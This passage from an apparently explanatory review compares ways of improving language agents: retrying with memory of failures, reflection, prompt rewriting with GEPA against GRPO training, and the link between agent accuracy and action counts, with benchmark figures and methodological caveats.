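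VEX² is the only method that beats plain retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 on WebShop. It also has the lowest censored average number of trials in every setting. With DeepSeek on WebShop, it needed 35 actions per solved goal, fewer than any method in the table above.

VEX²'s gains over retry are clear for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 nano but could be due to chance for GLM. Its lead over Reflexion shrinks to one point with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, where it scores 56% to Reflexion's 55%. The benchmark's designers also designed VEX², so its success needs independent confirmation, preferably on new tasks. With DeepSeek on WebShop, it also used more than twice as many tokens as plain retry.

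### Retrying failed bug repairs

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a different kind of task, software repair. The researchers collected 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix real bugs in Python programs. The agent retried each one five times from the original code, with different information about the failure each time.

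| What the agent received | Failures it then fixed, out of 181 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 54 |
| A shortened transcript of the failed attempt | 71 |
| A lesson the model wrote from that transcript | 67 |
| An automatic summary of the test results | 64 |
| The lesson and the summary | 72 |

All four kinds of memory outperformed plain retry by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the gains was statistically significant. Ye and colleagues estimate that detecting effects below about 10 points would require more tasks.

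The written lesson did no better than the transcript it came from. The transcript scored 1.7 points higher, with an interval from 4.9 points lower to 8.7 points higher. Shinn and colleagues found the opposite on HotPotQA, where reflecting on the last trial added eight points beyond the gain from seeing its record. Current models may read transcripts well enough to make a separate reflection unnecessary, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to tell.

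Memory may also work by prompting the agent to act at all. When the agent had some record of its failure, fewer retries left the code unchanged. Telling the agent only that it had failed made no significant difference. Some of the apparent gains shrank when Ye and colleagues ran the programs' full test suites, because agents that had seen earlier test results more often broke something else.

Reflections on failures may be more useful on later tasks than on retries. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), reflections meant for similar future tasks raised success on ALFWorld from 31% to 49%, but made little difference on a set of science tasks or on WebArena, a set of website tasks.

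### Rewriting prompts or training weights

Developers can also use an agent's failures to improve its starting prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with reinforcement learning. Its unit is the rollout, one run of the system on a task followed by scoring.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool, favouring those that score best on at least one validation task.
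2. It runs the prompt on a few training tasks and collects the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. A language model reads all this and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

GRPO, the method compared with GEPA, has the model attempt each training task several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. This requires access to the weights, whereas GEPA also works on models that only their developers can train.

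Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts on each of six benchmarks, using the small open model Qwen3 8B. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (fact-checking) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
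| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA wins on five of the six benchmarks, and its average lead across all six is about six points. More than 90% of that lead comes from two search tasks, HotPotQA and HoVer. On the other four benchmarks, GEPA is ahead by less than a point on average. A written strategy can help a great deal with search tasks. For instance, GEPA's prompt for HotPotQA tells the model to use its second search for whatever the first one missed.

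The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But GEPA used 3,593 rollouts there in total, and nobody could have known at rollout 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt later. Counting all rollouts, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO, which is still a large reduction. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, so testing fewer candidates on fewer tasks might reduce the total further.

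An equal number of rollouts also wouldn't give the two methods equal information, because GEPA's language model read transcripts and written feedback, while GRPO received only a score. This is a real advantage of GEPA where such feedback exists.

### What a larger budget might show

GRPO may have had too little training. After 24,000 rollouts it had gained one point on HotPotQA and lost one on IFBench, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that recent studies use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Stopping early could matter because Khatri and colleagues' training curves show that a method that improves more slowly can eventually perform better. GEPA might also have improved further with 24,000 rollouts, so the table doesn't show which method would win at that budget.

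Longer training can take a small model far beyond what reflection achieves. *BIPACE* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) lists ALFWorld results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model solves 4% of the games with an ordinary prompt, 22% with Reflexion and 75% after training with GRPO, while newer reinforcement-learning methods reach 87 to 94%. These figures don't include GEPA, and a stronger model would get more out of reflection. Still, they are a reason not to conclude from GRPO's weak results on HotPotQA that rewriting prompts generally beats training.

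The ranking of GEPA, a prompt-rewriting method, also depends on the budget at the low end, where the method can run out of calls. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs limited to 250 calls returned the original five-word prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of runs did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

Later comparisons are less one-sided than the original. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Chang and Chen (2026) got competitive results with a simpler prompt search method but found that GRPO did better on some tasks. It suggests that results differ because some tasks need only a short instruction, while others need changes that prompt search doesn't easily find.

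Researchers can at least equalise the number of rollouts. *P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with GRPO, counts validation runs and calls to the reflecting model as rollouts. In each pass through the training tasks, the combined method uses six rollouts per task for training and two for improving prompts, while the matching version of GRPO uses all eight for training.

### Do more successful agents use fewer actions?

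In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 agents 557 tasks in simulated phone apps, with a limit of 50 steps per task. Agents with higher accuracy used fewer actions on average, with a correlation of −0.67. This is some evidence that the most successful agents also use the fewest actions. If that were always true, a separate efficiency score would add little.

That figure includes failed runs, and an agent that gets stuck keeps acting until it reaches the limit. Of the 2,036 runs that reached the limit, fewer than 1% succeeded, and 83% contained the same action at least three times in a row. The most accurate agent, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 14 actions per task, and the least accurate, V-Droid, averaged 33. But V-Droid reached the limit on 313 tasks, while Opus reached it on only 33 tasks. If each of those runs used 50 actions, both agents averaged about 12 actions on their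 remaining tasks.

Feng and colleagues also divided the number of actions each agent took by the number a human annotator needed, counting only the tasks the agent solved. This ratio correlated more weakly with accuracy, at −0.46, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 19 agents. GPT-5.4 had the best ratio, 1.56, but solved only 29% of the tasks, while Opus solved 50% with a ratio of 1.98. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because weaker agents tend to solve only the easier tasks.

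Comparing versions of one agent avoids some of these problems. In *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026), adding memory and self-reflection raised success from 24% to 43% and reduced the average number of steps on solved tasks from 24.5 to 19.3. The drop in steps is more impressive because the improved agent probably solved some harder tasks. But more reflection wasn't always better. When only self-reflection was added, allowing up to six calls instead of three to the model that criticises the agent's plans lowered the average score from 64 to 53.
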